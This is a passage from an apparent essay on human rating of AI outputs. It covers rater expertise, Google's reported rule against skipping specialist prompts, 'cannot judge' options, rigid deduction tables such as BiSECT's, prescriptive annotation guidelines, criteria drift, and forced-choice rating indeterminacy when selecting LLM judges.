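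An alpha below zero can arise when one group scores consistently lower than the other, so it does not necessarily mean that the ratings were worse than random guessing. This may have happened with fluency, where the crowd's alpha with the experts was −0.39 and Gemma 3's was −0.38. The gap on consistency also does not prove that the crowd lacked expertise. A rater without a degree in the subject can check a summary against its source if they have the time and know that "consistency" means doing this. Better instructions might have closed part of the gap.

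Like the goal-displacement study, *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used Prolific recruits, but their agreement was low. Its 468 workers judged how well 900 chatbot responses supported human agency, roughly people's control over their own decisions. The mean alpha between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.320. The paper suggests that limited knowledge or limited time may explain why the workers often disagreed with its LLM judge. Each response received about 5.2 assessments, so each worker rated only about ten responses, while Ariel and Laban's recruits rated 191 each. Less practice and a vaguer criterion could each explain some of the difference in agreement between the two studies.

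Hiring experts doesn't guarantee reliable ratings of specialised medical work. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had experts and non-experts rate AI-written analyses of a lung cancer problem. It reports intraclass correlations, which are near 1 when raters agree and near 0 when their disagreements are large compared with the differences between items. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.15 for the two experts and 0.11 for the non-experts. The experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference they found between AI agents with and without added skills. The sample was small and the two groups' ratings followed different designs, so the study can't show which group was better. It does show that two experts were too few to confirm a 0.39-point difference between the agents.

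Experts can also agree more on one criterion than on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts both rated 60 AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. A lay rater who reached 0.40 with an expert would be doing badly on soothing but as well as another expert on endorsing.

Experts still need instructions because their training covers the subject but not the project's rating scales. The three certified psychiatrists who rated 360 AI responses for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, discussing what each point meant and comparing practice ratings.

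A project can also divide the work by subject. In *Safer or Luckier?*, a study for the AI company Cohere, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) collected judgements about which of two responses was safer. They used a detailed rubric and many examples to train their own annotators to judge misinformation, toxicity, self-harm and sexually explicit content. For child sexual abuse material, they used specialists from an outside firm, two of whom rated each pair and agreed 97 percent of the time. No lay group rated the same pairs, so the figure doesn't show that specialists were necessary, but this division reserves the more expensive raters for the subject where a mistake matters most.

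### The Gemini skipping rule

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its rules for contractors who rate answers from its chatbot, Gemini. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or maths. The new guidance said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," and told contractors to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked subject knowledge. They could now skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

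Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

This defence is reasonable if the form has separate scores for format, tone and accuracy and lets the rater leave accuracy blank. Someone who knows nothing about cardiology can tell that a table is unreadable. If the form requires an overall score, however, the rater has to guess whether the medical content is right, and the note will only help if someone reads it before using the score. Averaging many ratings doesn't solve this either, because the errors that raters share remain in the average.

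The public accounts don't explain how the form worked or whether specialists also saw the difficult prompts. In 2023, Google began to build a team of specialists, "super raters" with advanced degrees, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). That article, which draws on reporting by WIRED, is about contract raters who lost their jobs in 2025 and doesn't mention the skipping rule. No later report seems to have established how the rule affected the ratings or whether it is still in force.

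### How a "cannot judge" option changes the data

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, of which 70 are everyday ones and 30 need a specialist to check. It gets 63 of the everyday answers and 15 of the specialist answers right, so its true accuracy is 78 percent. Lay raters judge the everyday answers correctly. If they must also judge the specialist answers, they might accept 27 of the 30 because those answers read well. The reported accuracy would then be (63 + 27) / 100, or 90 percent.

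If the raters instead choose "cannot judge" for all 30 and the team averages the rest, the result is 63 / 70, which is also 90 percent. The headline figure is no more accurate, but the team now knows which 30 answers nobody has checked and can send them to a specialist, whose ratings would bring the figure to 78 percent. With forced ratings, the team can't tell the 12 wrong answers that the raters accepted from the correct ones.

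Skipped ratings can also distort a comparison between two models. If one model writes more technical answers, raters will skip more of them, and its average rating will come from an easier set of questions. The team should compare the models only on questions where it has ratings for both, and report separately how often raters skipped each model's answers.

Agreement scores depend on how the team treats skipped items. Suppose two raters both give a verdict on 70 of 100 items and agree on 63 of them. Both choose "cannot judge" on another 20, and only one of them does on the last 10. Agreement is 90 percent if the team leaves out every item that either rater skipped, and 83 percent if it counts "cannot judge" as an answer. It is best to report both figures, because the first covers only the verdicts and the second also covers whether the raters agree about what they can judge. *Towards Scalable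 Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports a measure similar to the second for a related task, in which experts scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management or marked them as not scorable. Its kappas, which cover both the decision to score and the scores themselves, were between 0.45 and 0.64 even after several rounds of practice.

A "not applicable" rating can also be a mistake. In the goal-displacement study, the recruits marked the constraint score "not applicable" 11 times on items that did contain a constraint, about 6 percent of their ratings on that scale. Ariel and Laban treated these ratings as missing, but a rater who says there is no constraint when there is one may have made the kind of error the agreement score is meant to detect. The kappa of 0.90 could therefore be slightly too high.

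Such cases would be easier to interpret if raters could choose between "This criterion doesn't apply to the answer", "The item lacks the information I need" and "I don't know enough about the subject". Each calls for a different response from the team, and only the last is a reason to find an expert. Raters will guess if skipping an item pays nothing, and some will skip whatever looks tedious if skipping pays as much as a careful rating. A small set of items with known answers can show whether a rater skips the ones they would have got wrong or just the long ones.

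Even a well-designed option catches only the gaps that raters know they have, so it would not have caught the warfarin answer. If a fluently written mistake on a topic could hurt someone, the team should send all items on that topic to specialists without waiting for a lay rater to ask for help.

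## Criteria and procedures that do not fit every output

A pharmacist who rates the answer about warfarin will see that it is dangerous, but the instructions may still produce the wrong score. If the rule is "take off one point for each factual error", the answer gets 4 out of 5. So does an otherwise sound answer that gives the wrong year for the drug's approval. The rule gives every error the same weight, so the pharmacist can't score the dangerous answer lower.

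### Complexity and rigidity

Ruan and colleagues treat needless complexity and rigidity as one flaw, but their examples illustrate complexity more than rigidity. In one, raters score a website's interface from 1 to 10 while considering nine things, from font choices to loading speed. In another, they must conduct a "comprehensive interrogation of the quantifiable parameters" behind an experiment and turn their insights into a ranking. Ruan and colleagues call these instructions strict, but raters would find them hard to disobey because they don't specify what to do about any particular finding.

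By contrast, the citation rule from the start is short but rigid. This version would fit more items: "If the user asked for fiction, skip this question. If the user asked for sources, check that every main claim has one. Otherwise, check only claims about health, law or money." It is several times longer and harder to follow, but the birthday poem no longer loses points.

*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces story-rating instructions that include notes for stories the scale did not fit. Some stories broke off mid-sentence, so one note told raters to judge them as if they had ended just before the unfinished sentence. Another note said that a story which ignored its prompt should lose marks only for relevance, and added, "Do not rate 1 everywhere." Each note lengthened the instructions but prevented a bad result that the scale alone would have produced.

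Zhang, Gao and their co-authors then had a language model expand such instructions into step-by-step procedures with fuller descriptions of each score. Different LLM raters agreed more with one another when they used the expanded versions. The researchers didn't test these versions on people, who may skim a longer text.

Cutting words makes an instruction simpler, but it also makes it more rigid if the words removed were the exceptions. Ruan and colleagues' improved website instruction reduces the nine considerations to three: aesthetics, navigation and functionality. It is easier to read, but a rater still has to decide on one score for a beautiful site whose menu doesn't work.

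### Where rules stop fitting

The rigid part of the website task is that raters must give each item a single number. One number cannot accurately describe an item that is excellent in one respect and poor in another, and each rater will balance the two differently unless the instructions give weights.

Scoring each criterion separately doesn't guarantee better agreement, though it is the obvious remedy. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which concerns students' written answers and not AI outputs, human raters agreed more on overall performance than on individual criteria. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics. Part of the advantage of an overall score may be illusory, because totals can hide disagreement. If one rater gives an answer 4 for evidence and 2 for reasoning and another gives it 2 and 4, their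 totals match even though they disagree on both criteria.

Sometimes the procedure contradicts the criterion. Ruan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task in which raters score summaries for coherence and other qualities sentence by sentence, then add up the scores. If a summary reads, "The council closed the bridge in March. Engineers had found cracks in two supports. It will reopen next year," and each sentence earns 5, the total is 15. The total is still 15 if the sentences are reversed, although the summary then opens with "It will reopen next year" and the reader doesn't learn what "it" is until the last sentence. This procedure would work well for spelling, but it cannot measure how well the sentences fit together, because a sum is the same in any order.

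Other requirements fit the items their writer had in mind but not others. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, examined 210 instruction documents for outsourced data work. Most of the work was labelling, though some tasks had workers compare search suggestions or check a model's decisions. In one task, workers with instructions for spotting adult content in images began to receive videos. Some were confused because the instructions no longer applied, and the client had to add directions for video. Another client's instructions for labelling street scenes at first covered pedestrians sitting on the ground or a bench, and a later update added people lying down.

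The video case shows that reusing instructions is risky, because a rule can stop fitting the outputs even if its wording stays the same. For example, "The answer must be in complete sentences" may work for months, until a new version of the chatbot starts to answer some questions with tables.

### The BiSECT deduction table

Fixed point deductions look like the most objective way to score, and the table that Ruan and colleagues reproduce shows how they go wrong. It comes from Joongwon Kim and colleagues' paper *BiSECT* (2021), in which three annotators rated how well systems had split long sentences into shorter ones. Each output started at 100 points and lost some for each kind of error:

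| Error | Mild, one sentence | Significant, one sentence | Mild, two sentences | Significant, two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 5–10 | 30 | 10–20 | 60–70 |
| Grammar | 5–10 | 25 | 10–20 | 50–60 |

The table's example of a mild error of meaning is a wrong pronoun, and its example of a mild error of grammar is a missing conjunction. Suppose the original sentence is "Anna lost her keys and phoned her brother, who brought her a spare set." Two systems split it:

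- **Output A:** "Anna lost her keys and phoned her brother. He refused to bring her a spare set."
- **Output B:** "Anna lost his keys, phoned her brother. He brought him a spare set."

Output A has a significant error of meaning in one sentence and scores 100 − 30 = 70. Output B has a wrong pronoun in each sentence and is missing an "and". A rater who takes the largest deductions also gives it 70 (100 − 20 − 10). Most readers could still work out what happened from B, whereas A reads fluently but gives a false account. The table allows this tie, although a lenient rater would give B 85.

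The scale can also rank a real output below a text that the researchers spoiled on purpose. Every batch included a control text in which the researchers had replaced four to eight words with random ones, and they instructed raters to give it 10 to 20 points. A real output with significant errors of both kinds in both sentences can only score zero.

A system can get the top score of 100 by copying the original sentence without splitting it, because a copy preserves the meaning and the grammar, and the table has no deduction for failing to split. This could happen in practice, since the paper's own examples include outputs that a model left as one sentence. The table also has no column for outputs with errors in three sentences. Raters may have marked unsplit outputs down anyway, since they were university students who had watched a training video and passed a qualifying round, and they entered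 their scores on a page titled "Rate Split Quality".

*BiSECT* reports collecting one overall rating because errors of grammar and of meaning were hard to tell apart. That is a sensible reason for a single score, but it conflicts with a table that requires raters to distinguish the two kinds of error to work out the score.

Raters had instructions to give the control texts between 10 and 20, and the average ratings on the two test sets were 13.2 and 11.9. The paper takes these low ratings as a sign that the ratings were reliable. The averages show that raters noticed the random words and followed the instructions, but they do not show whether the deductions suit ordinary outputs.

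Most real outputs scored high, so the trouble at the bottom of the scale probably arose rarely, and the ties matter more. On the main test set, the model trained on the new data averaged 93.8 and the same model trained on older data averaged 88.2. An average loss of about 6 points could come from one wrong pronoun in nearly every output, or from a sentence with the wrong meaning in one output out of five. Some of the test sentences came from European Medicines Agency documents, where wrong meanings would be much worse than wrong pronouns.

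Ruan and colleagues' students did not label this table inflexible, so the only evidence that it is rigid is the arithmetic. Nobody seems to have rated the same outputs again on a different scale, and doing so might well leave the ranking of the systems unchanged.

### What raters do with a rule that does not fit

If raters must take off a point for every uncited claim, they may disagree about how to score a birthday poem with four lines about the user's grandmother. A rater who applies the rule literally gives the poem 1 out of 5. A rater who quietly ignores the rule gives it 5, as does one who takes "claim" to mean a statement a reader might want to check.

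Raters who ignore the criterion and raters who reinterpret it give the poem the same score, but they can score other items differently. If the next answer says that Paris is in France without citing a source, the rater who made an exception only for the poem takes off a point, but the rater with the private definition doesn't.

Money is one reason workers obey instructions. Miceli and Posada interviewed 55 people, including workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Argentina. The Venezuelan workers earned about 20 dollars a week on average, when the country's minimum wage was reportedly around one dollar a month. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned between 5 and 12 dollars, so anyone banned before then lost the money. Platform workers also had no way to send feedback to the client. One of them, Rodolfo, complained that a platform could expel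 people even if they had followed the instructions thoroughly.

Under these conditions, workers may distrust even an invitation to use their own judgement. One set of instructions began, "We value your individual opinion," and ended with a warning that judges who gave low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". A prudent worker would try to guess the client's opinion. A worker named Gonzalo described doing roughly this when labelling hate speech. The real posts were more complicated than the basic examples in the instructions, so he had to interpret them while knowing that the client would mark some of his answers wrong. He expected, for example, that "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful.

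A machine-learning engineer at a German company told the researchers, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." A team that defines noise this way can't discover that a rule is bad, because a rater who departs from the rule after seeing that it gives the wrong result just looks careless in the data.

These interviews explain why raters obey but can't show how often they do. Miceli and Posada were studying power, and they chose workers with unusually few alternatives. A graduate student rating chatbot answers for a friend's project has much less to lose by objecting.

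Quiet disobedience is harder to document, because a rating doesn't record which rule produced it. *LMUnit* (2024) offers a hint. Its annotators answered a set of yes/no questions about two responses, then chose the one they preferred. They chose the response that passed the most questions 89 percent of the time. In the remaining cases their preference didn't match the count, which was visible only because the form asked for both. If the form had included only the questions, a rater who disliked the result might have changed an answer to get the total that seemed right.

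### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Some projects have good reason to want raters to set their own views aside and label things consistently. Cecilia, another worker in Miceli and Posada's study, recalled being told in training to think like a machine. The trainers explained that if a worker labels a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car will learn to treat it as one.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive instructions. Under prescriptive instructions, annotators apply a single view set out in the guidelines, while under descriptive instructions they give their own views, as in a survey. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive instructions, whereas a researcher who wants to know how people differ about hate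 speech needs descriptive ones.

Writing prescriptive guidelines takes knowledge of the topic and the data, and annotators need training to apply them. The guidelines can shut out minority views, and they never cover everything, so annotators still have to use their own judgement in the gaps. But the view they impose is written down, so anyone can criticise it, and a disagreement is a useful sign that either an annotator or the guideline is wrong. With descriptive instructions, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the label doesn't show which. Representing a population may also require dozens or hundreds of annotators for each item.

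To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had 60 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly split the annotators into three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

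| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group's question sounded just as strict as the prescriptive group's, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their own opinion, and they tended to disagree about the same posts. The strict tone, without the detail to support it, seems to have achieved nothing, and the resulting data represented neither a policy nor an honest survey of opinion.

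The guidelines got people to use the less common label for the same posts, but hardly changed how often they used it. Applying the kappa formula to these figures gives that label a share of about 17 percent of the prescriptive group's answers and 20 percent of the others'. The high kappa is therefore not a result of the guidelines leading everyone to give nearly every post the same label.

This was a labelling task with one topic and one set of guidelines, and it measured agreement, not validity.

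Whether instructions are prescriptive or descriptive does not determine how rigid they are. With a long content policy that has separate rules for quotations, jokes and news reports, raters all apply a single view but still treat different items differently. With the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", raters give their own opinion, but one who finds the post hateful in one context and harmless in another must still answer yes or no.

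### Criteria that change as people see outputs

Even people who write their own criteria often find that the criteria don't fit. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models try a tool for evaluating outputs. Most worked on the supplied task, in which a model read 100 tweets and listed the names it found in each. The participants marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria, which the tool turned into automatic checks.

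Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One participant said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

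That rule also shows that a short criterion can be read in more than one way. The participants all had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not produce the entry "Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" in the list without the hash sign. The tool wrote the same check for both, and it matched only one participant's grades.

Drift can correct a rule that was too strict, but it can also lower the standard to whatever the model manages. Drift partway through a comparison is also unfair. Suppose two models each produce 50 lists, and ten of each model's lists contain one word that isn't a proper noun. A rater who grades the first model under "all" passes 40 lists. If the rater then relaxes the rule to "most" for the second model, all 50 pass. The second model's pass rate is 20 percentage points higher even though the two models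 performed equally well.

The rater can avoid this by going back over the earlier grades, as several of the participants wanted to do. One participant instead twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Miceli and Posada describe the same obedience, but here the rater had also made the rule.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to settle the criteria completely before people judge outputs. Their study can't prove that, because it had only nine volunteers in sessions of about an hour. The volunteers were new to the task, and a team that had already read several hundred outputs might have had little left to discover. The weaker claim, that nobody should fix criteria without first reading some real outputs, is well supported. One participant suggested that the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria.

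### Rubrics written for a single item

If no general rule fits every item, a project can write separate criteria for each item. For example, if a user requests a walking tour for elderly visitors, raters can check that the answer includes rest breaks and accessible routes. The request implies both, but neither would make sense as a criterion for all chatbot answers.

That example comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents 1,147 pairs of responses, each pair with a rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no checks, usually 4 to 6. Two annotators independently wrote checks from the user's request, without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged them and kept only what both supported. The team chose pairs that are hard to judge, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident.

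Zhang, Zhou and their co-authors tested the rubrics on automatic judges, not human raters. Judges using machine-written rubrics picked the better response about 58 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They report a 27 percent gap in accuracy in favour of human-written rubrics. So a rubric made for one item can still fail to fit it. A check for something the user never needed could mislead human raters too, and it might look more authoritative than a general rule because it mentions the user's own request.

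People wrote the successful human-written rubrics without looking at the responses they would apply to, which also counts against the strongest form of Shankar and colleagues' claim. The two results don't quite conflict, because choosing the better of two responses is easier than grading each one on its own, and the *RubricBench* team did check some rubrics against other responses and revise them where needed. The reviewer also removed subjective checks, so the method suits requests with definite requirements better than requests for poems.

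Both sets of rubrics in that test were specific to the item, so it doesn't compare specific criteria with general ones. *LMUnit* comes closer to that comparison. Annotators there wrote 4 to 8 yes/no questions for each user query, and those who judged responses with such questions reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Annotators who chose between two responses reached 0.04, barely better than chance. The paper reports a gain of 48 percent over this method and 20 percent over ordinary rubric-based scoring. The first figure matches the difference between the two kappas, so ordinary rubrics probably reached about 0.32.

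That is a large improvement in agreement, but it may come partly from writing the questions, which would have made annotators think about each query before judging anything. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate. No published study appears to have given human raters general and item-specific criteria for the same AI outputs and then checked both sets of ratings against an independent standard.

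*RubricBench* needed more than 5,000 checks, about five per pair, and most were drafted twice. That much work makes sense for a benchmark that many teams will reuse, but a study that rates 170 outputs once will usually do better with a general rule and a few well-chosen exceptions.

### When a strict rule is right

A strict rule is appropriate when it matches exactly what the evaluation is meant to measure. If the user asked for at most 200 words, a rater should count the words in the output. If a company wants to know whether its chatbot follows its self-harm policy, raters should apply that policy even where they disagree with it.

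A rule is risky when it stands in for another quality, as citations do for calibration or sentence scores do for coherence. Before adopting such a rule, its writer can search real outputs for good answers that break it and bad answers that satisfy it. If a varied sample contains neither, the rule is probably safe. If they turn up quickly, the rule needs exceptions, or raters need permission to use their judgement.

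The number of people who rate each item also matters. Suppose raters must say whether an answer is acceptable. Using their own judgement, each is right 85 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A strict rule gives the right verdict on 92 percent of answers, and everyone who follows it gets the other 8 percent wrong.

| Raters per item, majority vote | Own judgement | Strict rule |
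|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 92% |
| 3 | 94% | 92% |
| 5 | 97% | 92% |

The rule has a clear advantage with one rater but none with three. Adding raters helps less in practice than in the table, because raters share some of their mistakes, but it doesn't help at all with a mistake that the rule requires everyone to make.

The rule is also wrong about the same kind of answer every time. If the 8 percent are all poems, the rule penalises whichever model writes more poems, and a larger sample will make that false difference look more certain.

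## Answer formats that allow only one rating

Answer options are part of the instructions and, like rules, can fit an item badly. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to make fun of a poem they wrote, and it replies, "This reads like a birthday card that lost a fight." The rater must then answer the question "Is the reply insulting? Yes or No." The words are insulting, but the user asked for an insult, and the rater has no guidance on whether that matters. A careful rater could find either answer reasonable.

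This question is a forced choice, meaning the rater must pick exactly one option. If a rater thinks both answers are reasonable and ticks Yes, their response looks the same in the data as one from a rater who never considered No.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition rating indeterminacy. It uses the term "response set" for all the options that a rater considers reasonable for an item. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) describes two causes, ambiguity and vagueness. The reply about the poem is an ambiguous case if the rating page hides the user's request, because the rater then can't tell a joke from abuse. It is a vague case if the rater can see the request but the instructions don't specify whether an invited insult counts.

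Forced choice meets the definition of over-rigid wording because a single tick suits only items with one reasonable rating, though these authors do not describe it that way.

### Why forced choices hide what raters think

Guerdan and colleagues describe the problem with a small mathematical model. It uses these symbols for an item i:

- **O** is the set of options, here Yes and No.
- **S** is one rater's response set.
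- **Q** is the collection of all possible response sets, here {Yes}, {No} and {Yes, No}.
- **θᵢ\*** is the response-set distribution, the share of raters who hold each response set. The asterisk means that the shares contain no careless mistakes.
- **Oᵢ** is the forced-choice distribution, the share of raters who pick each option when they can pick only one.
- **Fᵢ** is a table of probabilities for how raters with each response set choose when forced.
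- **Λ** is a table of ones and zeros that records which options each response set contains.
- **Ωᵢ** gives, for each option, the share of raters who consider it reasonable.

Two equations connect them:

Oᵢ = Fᵢ θᵢ\*

Ωᵢ = Λ θᵢ\*

For a yes/no question, the share who pick Yes in the first equation equals the share who hold {Yes} plus some fraction f of the share who hold {Yes, No}. In the second equation, the share who consider Yes reasonable equals the share who hold {Yes} plus the entire share who hold {Yes, No}.

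Suppose two groups of 100 raters judge the reply about the poem, and anyone who considers both answers reasonable is equally likely to tick either, so f is 0.5.

| Number of raters who | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| consider only Yes reasonable | 40 | 10 |
| consider only No reasonable | 60 | 30 |
| consider both reasonable | 0 | 60 |
| **tick Yes when forced** | **40** | **40** |
| **tick No when forced** | **60** | **60** |
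| consider Yes reasonable | 40 | 70 |
| consider No reasonable | 60 | 90 |

Both groups made the same forced choices, but they need different follow-up. Everyone in group 1 is sure of their answer, yet the answers contradict each other, so someone should ask how they understood the criterion. Most of group 2 has noticed that the instructions don't answer the question, and adding a sentence about invited insults would probably fix that.

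The 40/60 split doesn't determine the response-set distribution in the right column. That distribution has three shares that add up to 100 percent, so two of them are free to vary. The forced choices supply only one independent number, the share who ticked Yes, so infinitely many response-set distributions fit the same data. Knowing f doesn't help, because it is the same for both groups. A thousand more raters would only make the estimate of the 40 percent more precise.

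Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, the response-set distribution under their model can be recovered from forced choices if and only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that the number of options equals the number of possible response sets. A yes/no question meets this condition if it has a Maybe option and raters are instructed to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Longer scales are much harder to repair this way because a scale with K points has 2ᴷ − 1 possible response sets. A five-point scale, for example, has 31 possible response sets but only five options.

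The missing information is a single number, β, the chance that a rater who ticked No also considered Yes reasonable. It is 0 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, where 30 of the 60 raters who ticked No considered both answers reasonable. The share of raters who consider Yes reasonable is the share who ticked it plus β times the share who ticked No, which gives 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 percent for group 2. Without β, the ratings show only that this share is between 40 and 100 percent.

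The difference matters when someone acts on the ratings. Suppose a company blocks a reply if at least half the raters could reasonably call it insulting (a threshold τ of 0.5 in the paper). The company would block the reply based on group 2's opinions but not group 1's, even though the two groups' forced choices are the same.

### How forced choice can select the wrong LLM judge

Suppose two LLM judges rate the same reply, and group 2's opinions are the human standard. Judge A considers only No reasonable and answers No. Judge B considers both answers reasonable, as most of the group does, but answers Yes when forced to choose one. Most of the group ticked No, so judge A matches them and judge B doesn't.

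Comparing response sets reverses the order of the two judges. The people's figures are 0.7 for Yes and 0.9 for No. Judge A's are 0 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. Judge B's are 1 and 1, so they add up to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the mean squared error, which is this total averaged over all items. A lower figure is better.

Exact matching is still the usual test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which evaluated 21 judges, criticises exact matching because it does not correct for chance agreement. But a correction such as kappa would not help judge B, because it would be calculated from the same forced choices.

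Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The tasks covered qualities such as relevance, fluency, coherence, factual consistency and toxicity, and came from existing datasets with at least three human ratings per item. Some items were machine-written summaries, but others were online comments or pairs of sentences written by people, so part of the evidence comes from labelling tasks rather than ratings of AI outputs.

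Each model rated every item ten times with instructions to pick one option and ten times with instructions to pick all that could reasonably apply. The researchers then ranked the models by many measures of agreement with people. For each measure, they checked how well the top model did two tasks. One was filtering, where the model should block the same outputs people would. The other was estimating how common a quality is, such as the share of outputs that are toxic.

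Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen with response sets, though a gap that large was not typical, and on some tasks both formats led to the same judge. In an example that Guerdan and colleagues published with their paper's code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

The rankings go wrong because models differ in how they choose when two answers seem reasonable. An earlier version of the paper estimated β for eight models, and the estimates for the fluency of summaries ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Two models could therefore judge a summary the same way and still give it different ratings.

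### What the experiments assume

The human data in the comparison are partly hypothetical, because the datasets contained only forced choices and Guerdan and colleagues did not collect response sets from people. They assumed a value of β for the human raters, calculated the response sets it implied, and repeated this across the range of values they had found for the models. They also used the same β for every item in a task, although more raters are surely unsure about an invited insult than about a plain weather report.

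The size of the problem depends heavily on that assumed value. The earlier version found that the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole split of answers (such as 40/60) instead of only the majority answer, did nearly as well as response sets until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. A team that keeps the whole split loses little if the true value for people is 0.05, but could easily pick the wrong judge if it is 0.4. Asking a few dozen people to rate the same items in both formats would give a much better estimate of the true value, at least for one task.

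The test's design also favours response sets. Guerdan and colleagues score both jobs, filtering and estimating, against the human response sets, which gives an advantage to any measure that uses response sets to pick the judge. They argue that whoever uses the judge should decide what happens to doubtful items. A moderator may want to block anything that is toxic on some reasonable reading, and a forced choice leaves that decision to each rater's own habits. The argument is convincing for moderation but weaker when a company wants to know which of two replies customers would pick. Forced choice is the right measure there because customers do have to pick one.

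### Letting raters select every reasonable option

The most direct remedy is to change "choose one" to "select every answer that could reasonably apply". Group 2's doubts would then appear in the data, and the team could choose τ to suit the purpose. A filter for a children's app might use 0.2, and one for a comedy site might use 0.8.

Nobody seems to know how much longer raters take when they can choose more than one answer. Guerdan and colleagues warn in an earlier version of their paper that this format may add to raters' mental effort and so to the cost. In the notes published with their code, they suggest that it could save effort on a yes/no question, since a rater who is torn no longer has to agonise, but require more on tasks with many options. They call for more research.

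Some raters will also tick everything, because it is quick and hard to call wrong. Guerdan and colleagues report that even hasty response sets produce good rankings of judges, since the raters' mistakes affect the standard for every judge equally. That is more plausible for random mistakes than for a habit of ticking everything. If many raters always tick both boxes, the human figures rise for every item, and a judge with the same habit will look better than it is. A few items with only one reasonable answer would show which raters do this.

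Aggregation also becomes harder because there is no longer a single majority answer, ordinary kappa doesn't apply directly, and the result can change with the threshold τ. The reply about the poem counts as insulting to group 2 at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A team should set τ before it looks at the results, so that it can't pick the value that makes its model look best.

A cheaper design collects forced choices for all the items and adds response sets for about 100 of them to estimate β. In the experiments this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item, though the test assumed that β is the same for every item. Teams with only old forced-choice data cannot estimate β this way. The earlier version of the paper advised them to use KL divergence, but the notes with the code now recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both measures compare the full split of answers. Since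 the advice has changed, such a team would do well to try several values of β and check whether its preferred judge still ranks first.

On a five-point scale, raters could instead mark the lowest and highest scores they consider reasonable, such as 3 and 4. This would capture most doubts, which are usually between neighbouring points.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single rating and estimates the ambiguity afterwards. It studies labels for educational texts, not ratings of AI outputs. Two people who did not help set the reference labels (the labels treated as correct) follow the same instructions as the model, and the researchers compare how often the people and the model miss by one point or by more. If the model is one point off on 30 percent of items and the people on 20 percent, the method attributes 0.20 / (0.20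 + 0.30), or 40 percent, of the model's one-point errors to the task. One-point errors attributed to the task then make up 12 percent of all items, and those attributed to the model make up 18 percent.

This needs no new answer format, but the formula penalizes the model even when it does no worse than the people. If the people and the model are each off on 20 percent of items, the formula still counts 10 points against the model. It also uses totals, so it can't show which items have two reasonable ratings.

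### Ties between two answers

When raters compare two answers, the equivalent of Maybe is a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined human votes between pairs of models. The median tie rate was 21.1 percent where the two models were almost equally popular, and ties became rarer as the gap in popularity grew (a correlation of −0.575). If raters chose ties only to save effort, the tie rate should have little to do with how close the models were.

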